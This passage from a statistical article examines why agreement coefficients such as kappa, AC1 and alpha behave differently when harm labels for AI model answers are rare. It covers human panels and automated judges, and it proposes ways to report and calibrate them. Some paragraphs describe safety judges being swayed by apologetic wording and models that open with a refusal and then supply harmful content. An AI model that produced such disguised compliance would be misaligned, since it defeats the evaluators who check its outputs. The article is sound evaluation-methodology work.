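Zec and colleagues note that chance agreement for AC1 can never exceed 0.5, whereas for kappa it can approach 1. At a harmful rate of 2%, it is 0.09 for AC1 and 0.91 for kappa. AC1 therefore hardly corrects for chance on a very safe model, and the careful raters' AC1 of 0.933 is almost the same as their observed agreement of 0.939.

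The weak step is treating an even split of labels as a sign that raters are guessing, because labels can also split evenly when half the model's answers are harmful. Gwet justified the step for traits that are very common or very rare, where an even split would look suspicious. That justification doesn't apply to a comparison between a safe model and one that complies half the time.

AC1 varies with the harmful rate even when true reliability, as Gwet defines it, stays the same. Gwet defines true reliability as the share of cases on which both raters are certain, after excluding all cases where they agree by chance. If each rater guesses 20% of the time, true reliability is 0.78 at every harmful rate, but AC1 is 0.64 at a harmful rate of 50%, 0.74 at 10% and 0.77 at 2%. AC1 is close to true reliability when harm is rare, but the same panel still scores higher on the safer model. Gwet acknowledged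 that AC1 is furthest below the true value when the trait's prevalence is about 50%.

AC1 can also be high when the labels contain no information. In the York example, AC1 is 0.71 for observers A and B and 0.76 for A and C, even though C always says no. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) gives a more extreme case. Two raters each say yes to 90% of cases and never say no to the same one. They agree on 80% of cases, the lowest figure possible given how often they say yes. AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

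AC1 can separate careful raters from random ones on a dangerous model, but barely on a safe one. When 2% of answers are harmful, the careful raters each mark 4.7% of answers harmful and have an AC1 of 0.93. Two people who marked 4.7% at random, without reading anything, would have an AC1 of 0.90. When half the answers are harmful, the careful raters have an AC1 of 0.76, while random raters who marked the same share of answers harmful would have 0.01.

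### AC2 and graded scales

AC2 applies the same idea to ordered scores. Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, assigns every pair of scores a weight from 0 to 1, which sets how much credit a near miss earns. With quadratic weights on a five-point scale, the weight is 1 − (gap)²/16, so scores one point apart earn 15/16 of full agreement. Observed agreement is the average weight over pairs of ratings of the same answer. If T is the sum of the weights over all q² combinations of scores,

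chance agreement (AC2) = T × [π₁(1 − π₁) + π₂(1 − π₂) + …] / [q(q − 1)]

The five hypothetical models from earlier, whose raters never differed by more than one point, show how this behaves.

| Model | Ratings above 1 | Alpha, interval distance | AC2, quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 0.95 | 0.950 |
| B | 30% | 0.53 | 0.979 |
| C | 15% | 0.88 | 0.983 |
| D | 15% | 0.22 | 0.984 |
| E | 10% | −0.11 | 0.985 |

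Model E has the highest AC2, even though the raters never agreed that any of its answers deserved more than a 1. AC2 rises down the table as ratings above 1 become rarer. The same pattern appears across the eight models in the Appen study.

We can estimate from Appen's published counts what AC2 would be if we randomly shuffled a model's ratings across its answers. With quadratic weights, the shuffled value is about 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, compared with a published value of 0.964, and close to 0 for Pixtral 12B, compared with a published value of 0.773. Appen does not state which weights it used, but the shuffled value for Claude is still about 0.9 with linear weights or with refusals as a separate level. An AC2 of zero therefore means something different for each model, and the two published values are not comparable. Rescaling AC2 so that shuffled ratings score 0 turns it into Krippendorff's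 alpha with the matching distance, and the prevalence effect returns.

### Separate agreement on harmful and safe answers

Cicchetti and Feinstein (1990), who had described the kappa paradoxes, proposed that researchers always report two further figures alongside kappa. If both raters mark a answers harmful, both mark d safe, and they disagree on b + c, then

agreement on harmful answers = 2a / (2a + b + c)

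agreement on safe answers = 2d / (2d + b + c)

Statisticians usually call these positive and negative agreement. Positive agreement is the chance that, if we pick one of the raters' harmful labels at random, the other rater also marked that answer harmful. With more than two raters, the same calculation works over all pairs. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends the pair as the most informative summary of a two-by-two table for doctors, who want to know whether a colleague would reach the same diagnosis.

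Positive agreement makes no assumption about chance, so it doesn't remove the prevalence effect. For the careful raters, it falls from 0.87 to 0.36 as the harmful rate drops from 50% to 2%. But negative agreement rises from 0.89 to 0.97 over the same range, so the two figures together show that the low agreement is on the harmful labels. Observer C's positive agreement with A is 0, which is clearly a poor result.

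Scott's pi always equals positive agreement plus negative agreement minus 1, and kappa equals Scott's pi when the raters are equally strict. At a harmful rate of 2%, pi is 0.36 + 0.97 − 1, or 0.33. When nearly every answer is safe, negative agreement is close to 1, so kappa is close to positive agreement. A low kappa for a very safe model therefore means that raters seldom confirm each other's harmful labels.

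Judging positive agreement requires a baseline. Two people who flag answers at random confirm each other's flags as often as they flag answers overall, which is 46.5% of the time in the top row of the first table but only 4.7% at a harmful rate of 2%. The usual correction for this baseline gives (0.36 − 0.047) / (1 − 0.047) = 0.33, the same value as kappa. An evaluator can therefore report figures that are easy to interpret or correct them for chance, but not both, because the corrected figure is kappa.

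### Is kappa's dependence on prevalence a flaw?

Critics of kappa consider its low values an artefact of the formula, while defenders looking at nearly identical tables think those values reflect something true about the labels.

In an example from Gwet, two raters classify 125 people. Both say yes about 118, they disagree about the other seven, and they never both say no. Observed agreement is 94%, but Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet expects raters like these to be highly reliable, and so sees the low value as a flaw in the coefficient. AC1 for the same data is 0.94.

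Krippendorff's example is a test for a rare disease. Two doctors give it to the same 1,000 people, and each finds one case, but in a different person. They agree on 998 results but never agree that anyone is ill. Kappa, pi and alpha are all just below zero. In a passage Gwet (2013) quotes in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*, Krippendorff calls such a test "totally unreliable indeed" and thinks zero is the right value. Krippendorff was responding to *Assumptions behind intercoder reliability indices*, in which Zhao, Liu and Deng (2013) listed 24 assumptions behind agreement coefficients and illustrated them with 13 paradoxes and nine abnormalities.

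Gwet called this reply demagogic and made two objections. One reversed the example. Suppose the disease is so common that each doctor finds only one healthy person in 1,000, and they correctly agree on 998 patients. Kappa is still about zero, which Gwet took as proof that the low value has little to do with the quality of the test. But the reversal only swaps the names of the categories. The doctors never agree that anyone is healthy, so the results still don't help separate the sick from the healthy.

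Gwet's other, better objection is that whether a test can detect a rare disease is a separate question from whether two doctors agree, and needs a different study. With one positive result per doctor, nobody can tell whether the test is useless or is a good test that happened to perform badly.

The two sides also define reliability differently. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, defines it as the ability to rely on the data, and asks for a sample large enough to represent the diversity of the material. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, define it as true agreement between raters, without chance agreement. Krippendorff (2016) defended the first kind of definition in *Misunderstanding Reliability*, and Feng and Zhao (2016) replied in *Do Not Force Agreement* that reliability between coders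 is about the coders' consistency, not about what researchers can do with the data. Raters who correctly pass 980 safe answers out of 1,000 are consistent, whether or not their few harmful labels can be relied on.

### Is it a shortage of information?

Krippendorff has also argued that data with little variation hold little information about reliability. If nearly every label is "safe", the raters have had few chances to show that they can recognise a harmful answer. In 2011 Krippendorff proposed checking whether data contain enough information before interpreting a coefficient. Feng and Zhao reply that high agreement with low alpha also occurs in data that pass this check.

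Their reply is consistent with the arithmetic. Scarce information justifies a wide interval around kappa, but it can't explain why kappa is low on average. The careful raters would have a kappa of 0.33 at a harmful rate of 2% even if they labelled a million answers, 20,000 of them harmful. The information argument works best for small samples and for the undefined coefficients that result when every rating is the same.

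*A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* offers a better defence of kappa by relating it to how much labelling errors distort later analyses. Researchers often use labels to estimate an odds ratio, which compares the odds of some outcome in two groups. Labelling errors pull the ratio towards 1, and under certain conditions kappa indicates how strongly.

Suppose the careful raters label answers to two kinds of prompt. In both rows below, the true odds ratio is 4.1 and the raters' error rates are the same.

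| True harmful rates | Rates the raters would report | True odds ratio | Odds ratio from the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% and 33% | 61% and 32% | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 4% and 1% | 6.5% and 3.9% | 4.1 | 1.7 |

The labels preserve most of the difference between the prompts when harm is common, but false alarms hide most of it when harm is rare. As harm becomes rarer, kappa falls along with the usefulness of the labels, while AC1 rises. If the labels are meant to show which answers or prompts are worse, the fall in kappa is a useful warning. Vach argued in 2005 that kappa's dependence on prevalence does not matter, and Vach and Gerke hold that any reasonable measure must depend on prevalence as well as on the agreement rate.

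This defence does not make kappa a fair measure of the raters. A manager who replaced the panel because kappa dropped from 0.76 to 0.33 would be punishing people whose work had not changed.

### What should chance agreement measure?

Feng and Zhao's main complaint about alpha is that its estimate of chance agreement moves in the wrong direction as tasks get harder. They think it should rise, because raters guess more when a task is hard. They cite a controlled experiment and a simulation in which alpha's estimate fell as coding became harder, while AC1's rose.

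With two raters and two categories, though, Feng and Zhao's equations imply that the chance terms of AC1 and Scott's pi add up to 1. If one rises with difficulty, the other has to fall, and alpha is nearly the same as pi. Both terms depend only on how evenly the raters use the two labels, so the result shows that harder tasks led to more balanced labels in those studies. It would apply to harm labelling only if lopsided labels meant that the answers were easy to rate, which isn't necessarily true. In the Appen study, most ratings of GPT-5 were 1s, yet the raters agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

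Krippendorff, like Vach and Gerke, objects to AC1's chance term, 2P(1 − P), because it is the probability that two independent raters with the same habits will disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which Vach and Gerke find counterintuitive. This objection is weak on its own, because Gwet derived the formula differently and gave it another meaning. AC1's high scores for raters whose labels have no association are a bigger problem, and they remain however one interprets the formula.

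The dispute matters in practice because researchers apply verbal scales made for one coefficient to another. *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire*, which checked a Norwegian register of tonsil operations, relied on AC1 and observed agreement wherever AC1 and kappa differed, reasoning that unbalanced prevalence does not affect AC1. It described both coefficients on the same scale, where values of 0.81 and above are "almost perfect". On that scale, the careful raters' agreement at a harmful rate of 2% is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Landis and Koch devised the scale for kappa. Vach and Gerke reject its use for AC1, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, which adds that AC1 and kappa values cannot be compared.

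### Comparing the coefficients on the same data

Gwet tested the coefficients in a simulation with a prevalence of 95%. Two raters classified between 20 and 100 people, guessing by coin toss on some and getting the rest right. In the first setting, both raters guessed 5% of the time. In the second, one rater guessed 20% of the time and the other 5%. Across 500 samples for each setting and sample size, the average AC1 fell short of the true reliability by at most 2.1%, the average G-index (another name for PABAK with two categories) by 3.6% to 12.1%, and the average kappa by 32% to 60%.

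Vach and Gerke point out that the true value used for these figures comes from the same framework that Gwet used to derive AC1. It is no surprise, then, that AC1 lands closest to it. A simulation that defined reliability as the share of variation in labels due to real differences would have favoured kappa. Gwet's results still show that AC1 works as designed when raters guess in the assumed way and one category dominates.

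The simulation also measured how much each coefficient varied between samples. With 100 people and both raters guessing 5% of the time, the standard deviation was about 0.16 for kappa and 0.03 for AC1. In samples of that size, two models' kappas could easily differ by 0.2 by chance. Common software can hide this variation. In *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, Gwet (2020) drew 100,000 samples at each of several sizes from 3,500 simulated subjects rated by seven raters. A widely used variance formula from 1979, valid only for testing whether there is no agreement at all, produced "95%" intervals that contained the true kappa 56% to 60% of the time. Intervals from Gwet's replacement formula contained it 93% to 95% of the time.

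Real data show how little the choice matters when raters use the categories fairly evenly. Gwet reanalysed Hayes and Krippendorff's ratings of newspaper articles:

| Treatment of near misses | Fleiss's kappa | Alpha | Brennan-Prediger | AC1 or AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 0.470 | 0.477 | 0.500 | 0.509 |
| Credit by squared distance | 0.750 | 0.757 | 0.825 | 0.848 |

The order in the first row follows from how the coefficients calculate chance agreement. Without credit for near misses, chance agreement is never above 1/q for AC1, exactly 1/q for Brennan-Prediger, and never below 1/q for Fleiss's kappa. On complete ratings, AC1 is therefore never lower than the other two, so a team that wants a flattering number can choose it in advance. How much the team gains depends on how lopsided the labels are. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites a comparison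 by ten Hove and colleagues in which 20 coefficients gave significantly different results on the same datasets.

*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) compared the two coefficients on diagnoses of personality disorder. Nine raters took part in interviews with 67 patients, each interviewed twice, four to six weeks apart. Wongpakaran and colleagues, who included Gwet, found AC1 more stable than kappa and less affected by prevalence, and recommended considering it. But stability is a weak argument by itself, because a coefficient that gives random flagging 0.90 and careful rating 0.93 is also very stable, yet barely separates the two.

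### The question behind each coefficient

The coefficients disagree because they answer different questions:

| Coefficient | Assumption about chance | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | None | How often do two raters give the same label? |
| PABAK, Brennan-Prediger | A guesser uses every category equally often | How far is observed agreement above that of raters who guess evenly? |
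| AC1, AC2 | Raters guess on some answers, and balanced labels are a sign of guessing | How much do raters agree once we remove the estimated effect of guessing? |
| Kappa, pi, alpha | A guesser uses the categories as often as these raters did on these answers | How well do the labels separate this model's answers from one another? |
| Positive agreement | None | If one rater marks an answer harmful, how likely is another to do the same? |
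| Negative agreement | None | If one rater marks an answer safe, how likely is another to do the same? |

An evaluator needs the raters' sensitivity and specificity on each model to tell whether the panel was equally accurate on both. None of the coefficients in the table provides these, because estimating them requires either answers whose true labels are known or a statistical model with further assumptions about how raters err.

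## Do automated judges show the same effect?

Automated judges show the same effect. They are language models or classifiers that assign harm labels in place of a person, and the formulas for agreement are the same whoever supplies the labels. When nearly every answer gets the same label, two judges can agree on almost all of them and still have a kappa or alpha near zero. But a judge's error rates can also change from one rated model to another, and you can't tell from a low coefficient alone whether the cause is lopsided labels or a change in error rates.

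### The same judges on two kinds of query

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on answers to two groups of queries. The advice group had 300 queries that asked for decisions or advice in areas such as lending and hiring. The violence group had 56 queries about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. GPT-4o-Mini wrote all the answers, and Google Translate turned each query and answer into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi.

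The judges answered yes or no on six criteria: whether the answer was a refusal, was safe, was helpful, explained itself, gave enough warnings and handled cultural details well. A consistent judge should label an answer the same way in all six languages. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured this with the percentage of matching labels and with alpha, counting the six language versions as six ratings of one answer. These are the results for refusal:

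| Judge | Advice: matching labels | Advice: alpha | Violence: matching labels | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.88% | 0.86 | 96.24% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 100% | undefined | 96.12% | 0.91 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.37% | 0.16 | 93.70% | 0.86 |
| Command-A | 99.89% | 0.00 | 95.97% | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.78% | 0.67 | 99.35% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.89% | 0.00 | 98.36% | 0.96 |

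Command-A contradicted itself about 37 times as often on the violence queries as on the advice queries, yet its alpha was 0.91 for violence and 0 for advice. GPT-4o-Mini hardly ever refused to give advice, so the judges had almost no refusals to find. On the violence queries, the published figures imply that roughly a third of most judges' labels fell in the less common category.

A single differing label would produce Command-A's figures for advice. The judge labeled 300 answers in six languages, for a total of 1,800 labels. Suppose it called one answer a refusal in only one language. A third of the label pairs for that answer would mismatch, or 0.11% of all pairs, leaving 99.89% matching. Randomly shuffling the 1,800 labels would also give an expected disagreement of 0.11%, so alpha would be exactly 0. If the judge had also called a second answer a refusal in all six languages, the percentage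 of matching pairs would have stayed the same, but alpha would have risen to 0.86, the value for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two judges' coefficients may therefore differ because of one answer.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues report both figures and count a judge as reliable only if both are high. They warn that lopsided labels can lower alpha even when judges usually match, so they use the percentage to tell whether a low alpha reflects inconsistent judging or an artefact of the formula. They also warn against trusting the percentage alone.

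That is a sensible rule for deciding when someone has demonstrated reliability, but a judge that fails it isn't necessarily unreliable. One stray label in 1,800 is almost no evidence about whether Command-A can recognise a refusal. A second experiment suggests that it can. GPT-4o-Mini reworded each advice answer in ten ways, for example by making it more formal or shorter, and the judges labelled the new versions. Command-A's labels matched 99.47% of the time, slightly less often than before, but its alpha rose from 0.00 to 0.66. Gemma's rose from 0.00 to 0.82. We calculate from these figures that both judges still labelled fewer than 1% of the answers as refusals, so a rare label doesn't always produce a low alpha.

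Besides rare labels, disagreement about what a label means can also lower alpha. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the judges with one another on whether the English advice was safe, 74% of labels matched but alpha was −0.04. Claude Haiku 4.5 had labelled most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give it. Across all six languages, its labels matched the other judges' only 45% of the time, while the other five judges' labels matched one another about 93% of the time. These percentages help to show that the judges disagreed about what "safe" means.

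All of these answers came from one model, so the study compares kinds of query, not rated models. It had no human labels, so it measures consistency, not accuracy.

### Two judges, four rated models

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared rated models directly in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*. In October 2026 they sent the same prompts to four models. Each harmful prompt had two parts, a request such as "write a script" and the harmful act it was about. Each part could be in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gave nine configurations. Two judges, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash, labelled whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was unsafe, meaning it gave useful help with the harmful act.

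| Rated model | Answers to harmful prompts that Haiku marked unsafe | Kappa between the judges on unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 19.2% | 0.917 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 0.879 |
| DeepSeek | 6.1% | 0.878 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.2% | 0.081 |

(The percentages are our averages over the nine configurations.)

The judges disagreed about only 22 of GPT-5.4-mini's 2,691 answers (0.8%), compared with 1.7% of Gemini's. Kappa is still close to zero for GPT-5.4-mini because Haiku marked 5 of its answers unsafe, Qwen marked 19, and only one answer was marked by both. Even if Qwen's 19 had included all five of Haiku's, kappa would have been only 0.41. Zhou and colleagues advise against ranking GPT-5.4-mini against the other models by unsafe rate.

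This is a nearly pure prevalence effect. The judges, prompts and instructions were the same for all four models, yet the model with the fewest disagreements has by far the lowest kappa.

A pilot for the same study shows that rare harm does not always fully explain low agreement. The two judges had a kappa of only 0.213 on DeepSeek's unsafe answers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the pilot's lower rate of unsafe answers contributed (1.0%, compared with 4.4% across all of DeepSeek's answers in the main study), but they did not work out how much.

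In the main study, Qwen confirmed all 118 of Haiku's unsafe labels for DeepSeek and also labeled 1.2% of the remaining answers unsafe. If it had done the same in the pilot, kappa would have fallen from 0.88 to about 0.62, by a rough estimate. But kappa fell to 0.21, so the judges must also have disagreed more in the pilot. There are several possible reasons, since the pilot used different prompts and answers, and its judges read at most 4,000 characters of each answer.

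### Checking the judges against people

Because two automated judges can agree and both be wrong, Zhou and colleagues had two people label 185 of the answers without telling them which model had written each one or what the judges had decided. After settling the few disagreements, the researchers used the human labels as a reference.

| Comparison | Kappa, refusal (95% interval) | Kappa, unsafe (95% interval) |
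|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 0.946 (0.86–1.00) | 0.963 (0.85–1.00) |
| Haiku with the reference | 0.921 (0.82–1.00) | 0.780 (0.59–0.91) |
| Qwen with the reference | 0.946 (0.86–1.00) | 0.755 (0.57–0.89) |

The intervals for the judges' unsafe labels are wide because only 15 of the 185 answers were unsafe. Each judge caught 14 of the 15, a sensitivity of 93%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 99%. Haiku also flagged 6 of the 170 safe answers, and Qwen flagged 7.

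These kappas also depend on how Zhou and colleagues drew the sample. They took five or six answers at random from each of the 36 combinations of model and configuration, which gave each model an almost equal share, but they did not balance safe and unsafe answers. Each combination contained about 190 answers, so this was close to sampling in proportion to each combination's size. When they weighted the answers to correct for the remaining differences, the two unsafe kappas only moved from 0.780 to 0.783 and from 0.755 to 0.758.

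The kappas therefore describe an equal mixture of four models in which 8% of answers are unsafe, not any single model. Based on Haiku's labels for the full set, more than half of the unsafe answers in a sample like this would come from Mistral and almost none from GPT-5.4-mini, so the audit provides very little evidence about whether either judge would detect an unsafe answer from GPT-5.4-mini.

### Moving a judge to another model

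Evaluators often check a judge against human labels once, on answers from several models, and then use it on new models. The agreement they measured may not hold for the new models, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. The table below keeps Haiku's error rates from the audit and changes only the share of harmful answers.

| Harmful rate | Kappa with the human reference | Share of the judge's unsafe labels that are right |
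|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 96% |
| 20% | 0.87 | 87% |
| 8.1% (the audit) | 0.78 | 70% |
| 2% | 0.49 | 35% |
| 0.5% | 0.20 | 12% |

An automated judge will look better when tested on models that often comply with harmful requests than on a very safe model. A team that tests a judge only on its own well-behaved model might therefore reject one that would work well on other models.

This dependence can be easy to miss in a validation table. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared an automated judge with human labels on 270 answers and reported a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. These rates are 10 and 26 answers divided by all 270, so both depend on how many of the answers were unsafe. Normally, a false positive rate is the share of safe answers that the judge flagged, and a false negative rate is the share of unsafe answers that it missed.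 The published precision of 94.4% implies that about 193 of the 270 answers were unsafe, so both rates were about 13% under the normal definitions.

In this sample, 94% of the judge's unsafe labels were correct. On a safer model, where only 2% of answers were harmful, about 12% would be correct at the same error rates. The study treats its attack success rates as lower bounds because the judge's false negatives outnumbered its false positives, but on a model with few unsafe answers the same judge would overestimate harm.

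*Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops a statistical test for use with imperfect judges. It uses a small set of examples with known labels to estimate a judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate separately. These rates do not change merely because the share of harmful responses does, so they are a better basis than kappa or overall agreement for using the judge on another model.

### When the judge's own errors change

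A judge's sensitivity and specificity carry over to a new model only if that model's answers are about as easy to judge as the old ones. Zhou and colleagues' data suggest that they often aren't. Haiku flagged 3.5% of the safe answers in the audit as unsafe. At that rate, it would have flagged about 95 of GPT-5.4-mini's 2,691 answers even if all of them had been safe, but it flagged only 5. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97% of the harmful prompts in every configuration, and a refusal is probably easier to recognise as safe than an answer that gives partial help. The 3.5% is therefore an average over models with very different false-alarm rates, and the lowest row of the table above is too pessimistic for a model that nearly always refuses.

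Kappa can't distinguish this kind of change from a change in the harmful rate. With Haiku's error rates from the audit, kappa falls to 0.49 if the harmful rate drops from 8% to 2%, even though the judge is no worse. It would fall to about the same value if the harmful rate stayed at 8% and the judge began to miss half of the unsafe answers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) separated the two causes by holding the harmful rate at 50% for four open-weight models. It used human labels to select equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for every combination of model and attack. The judges' accuracy still varied with the rated model, and an attack whose results were hard to judge on one model could be easier to judge on another. Because the harmful rate was fixed, these differences must come from the judges' errors. It is less clear how large they would be in ordinary use, because people labelled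 only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals and made the sample unusually difficult.

The Spring Health study of chatbots and suicide risk also compared an automated judge with human raters separately for each rated model. Bentley and colleagues used GPT-4o as the main judge and gave it the same scoring form that the clinicians used. The table gives alpha with its 95% interval.

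| Rated chatbot | Judge with the clinicians' majority rating | Clinicians with one another |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.92 (0.86–0.96) | 0.81 (0.75–0.87) |
| GPT-5 | 0.78 (0.69–0.86) | 0.72 (0.65–0.79) |
| Gemini 3 | 0.71 (0.61–0.80) | 0.73 (0.66–0.79) |

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 3, because the judge's intervals for them do not overlap, even with only 30 conversations per chatbot. Scarce harm is a less obvious explanation than in the other studies. Across the three chatbots, the clinicians gave the worst rating 24% of the time and the best 31%, although the mix may have differed between chatbots. GPT-4o was also judging its own conversations, which might have helped it, but Bentley and colleagues found similar differences between the chatbots with three other judges. The clinicians were also most consistent when rating GPT-4o, which suggests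 that its answers were easier to rate.

When Bentley and colleagues added the judge to the panel as one more rater, alpha over all the conversations was 0.76, almost the same as the 0.77 for the clinicians alone. The judge's 0.92 against the majority rating doesn't show that it was more reliable than the clinicians, because a majority rating smooths out individual clinicians' quirks and is therefore easier to match than a single clinician's rating.

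### Apologies and other matters of style

A model's style can change a judge's errors even when its answers are equally harmful. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this on 11 judges by adding superficial features to existing answers. In one test, the judge compared an answer with a copy that was identical except for an added opening, "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this". The judge had to choose the safer answer or call it a tie, and a tie was correct.

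Most judges chose the apologetic copy more often than the original. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the apologetic copy's win rate was 97 percentage points higher than the original's, and with GPT-4o it was 83 points higher. With Command R it was 49 points lower, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected by the apology.

The effect was smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models, which is closer to normal use. Adding an apology to all of one model's answers changed that model's win rate by more than 2 percentage points for nine of the 11 judges, and by 15 points for GPT-4 Turbo. These shifts are large enough to change which of two similar models looks safer.

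These judges chose between two answers rather than labelling single answers for harm, and they date from 2023 and 2024. Newer judges may be less susceptible to this error. If a judge treats an apology as a sign of safety, its errors will depend on how each rated model words its answers. It will miss more harm from a model that apologises and then complies, and it may wrongly flag more refusals from a model that declines without apologising.

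Checking a judge against human labels may not reveal a bias toward apologies. If most of the safe answers in the test set contain an apology, a judge can match human labels closely by treating an apology as a sign of safety. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's results, Llama 3 70B agreed with people more often than any other single judge (71% of the time) but favoured the apologetic copies by 66 points. Apologies hardly affected Command R Plus, which tied for the lowest agreement with people, at 62%.

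Agreement between judges is even weaker protection, because two judges that share a bias toward apologies will make the same mistakes, which raises their kappa. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had more success with a panel of three judges chosen partly for their opposing biases. The panel's majority vote was much less sensitive to style than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the two answers still affected it.

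## How should ratings be collected and reported so that models can be compared?

Evaluators should report agreement separately for each rated model, with enough detail for readers to see why two models' figures differ. A single coefficient pooled across models can be high even when the labels barely distinguish one model's answers from one another.

### Pooled and per-model coefficients

Suppose the two careful raters from earlier, each with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, label equal numbers of answers from two models. Kappa is 0.76 for the model with a 50% harmful rate, 0.33 for the one with a 2% harmful rate, and 0.76 for both models' answers combined.

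The pooled kappa is a weighted average of the two models' kappas and the number 1. Each model's weight depends on the variance of its labels, and the weight of the 1 depends on how far apart the two models' average labels are. In this example, the dangerous model gets 65% of the weight, the safe model 12%, and the 1 gets 23%. The safe model gets little weight because nearly all its labels are the same.

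In an extreme case, the pooled kappa can come entirely from the difference between models. If every answer from one model is harmful and every answer from the other is safe, the same raters have a kappa of 0 on each model and 0.76 on the two combined. Their labels distinguish the harmful model from the safe one but don't show which of a model's answers are worse.

The effect is smaller in the first Appen batch. If we treat the harm scale as interval, differences between the four models make up about a sixth of the total spread of ratings, and removing them lowers the pooled alpha only from 0.78 to 0.74. But the spread within Claude Sonnet 3.5's answers makes up 7% of the total, so its own alpha could have been almost anything without changing the pooled alpha much.

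Guggenmoos-Holzmann (1996), in *The Meaning of Kappa*, studied samples that mix two populations, such as people with and without a disease. In her account, a rater decides some cases systematically and guesses on the rest, and a chance-corrected coefficient should estimate the share of systematic decisions. In a mixed sample, that share is the weighted average of the two populations' shares. If two groups score 0.76 and 0.33, a coefficient that measured this share would give 0.54 for an equal mixture of them. Kappa gives 0.76 for the mixture, so it can't be measuring the share in all three samples.

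### A shared set of calibration answers

To find out whether a panel worked equally well on two models, an evaluator can give it some of the same answers both times. The steps are:

1. Collect answers from several models that cover the whole harm scale, including borderline ones.
2. Have experts settle the correct label for each.
3. Mix these answers into every model's batch, in the same proportion and without marking them.
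4. Calculate the raters' sensitivity, specificity and alpha on the calibration answers alone.

If alpha on the calibration answers stays the same while alpha on the models' own answers drops, the raters probably haven't become worse in general. Appen could have used a set of calibration answers to link its two panels. Regularly including clearly harmful answers might also keep raters from shifting their standards during a long run of safe ones.

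The set should contain many safe answers, because false alarms cause most of the loss in kappa when harm is rare. Even with 300 safe answers rated once each, an estimated specificity of 0.97 would have a 95% interval from about 0.95 to 0.99. If 2% of answers are harmful, the predicted kappa would be 0.23 at the low end of that interval and 0.57 at the high end.

A test before the work starts is less informative. The 32 annotators for *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that look up documents, first took a 100-item test with a pass mark of 95%. All of them passed, with a median score of 97%. Two people who are each right 97% of the time must agree on at least 94% of items, but the annotators' first codings of the survey's main category matched only 89.8% of the time, probably because the real papers were harder to code than the test items.

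Raters' error rates on harm labels can change with the style of a model's answers. A calibration set built before models began giving partial, safe help would have too few answers of that kind. Evaluators therefore need to add answers from new models while keeping enough old ones to make ratings comparable across batches.

### Asking about refusal first

With a two-stage label, the rater first records whether the model refused or engaged with the request, and scores how harmful the answer is only if the model engaged. This separates two questions that a single harm scale can mix up. The evaluator reports one reliability coefficient for each stage.

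Krippendorff set out a similar scheme for the text-analysis program ATLAS.ti. One coefficient measures whether coders agree on which passages are relevant, and another measures whether they agree on the codes for passages they have both assigned to a topic.

Rating refusal first and harm second would stop confusion between refusals and harmless replies from lowering the harm coefficient, and stop easy agreement on flat refusals from raising it. It would not widen a narrow spread of harm scores. In the Appen data, only 12% of Claude Sonnet 3.5's non-refusal ratings were above 1, so the second-stage coefficient would still depend on few harmful labels.

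The second stage can compare harm ratings only for answers that both raters marked as engaged. Answers on which the raters disagree about engagement drop out, and these may be the hardest to rate, so the evaluator should report how many there were. The form should also include a rule that an answer counts as engaged if it opens with a refusal and then supplies the harmful content. Otherwise, the most deceptive failures would never get a harm score. The overall harmful rate should still be a share of all answers, including refusals.

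### How many answers are enough?

A random sample of 200 answers from a model with a 2% harmful rate contains about four harmful ones. If the evaluator finds exactly four, the 95% interval for the harmful rate runs from 0.8% to 5.0%. The interval for kappa is wide too:

| Harmful rate | Kappa | 95% interval with 200 answers | Answers needed for an interval of ±0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.67–0.85 | about 160 |
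| 2% | 0.33 | 0.04–0.61 | about 1,630 |

These intervals use the replacement formula that Gwet proposed for Fleiss's kappa. It calculates each answer's contribution to kappa, then divides the standard deviation of the contributions by the square root of the number of answers to get the standard error. At a 2% harmful rate, an answer that both raters mark safe contributes 0.36, one they disagree on contributes −4.0, and one they both mark harmful contributes 13.8. Among 200 answers, one extra answer that both raters mark harmful raises kappa by about 0.07.

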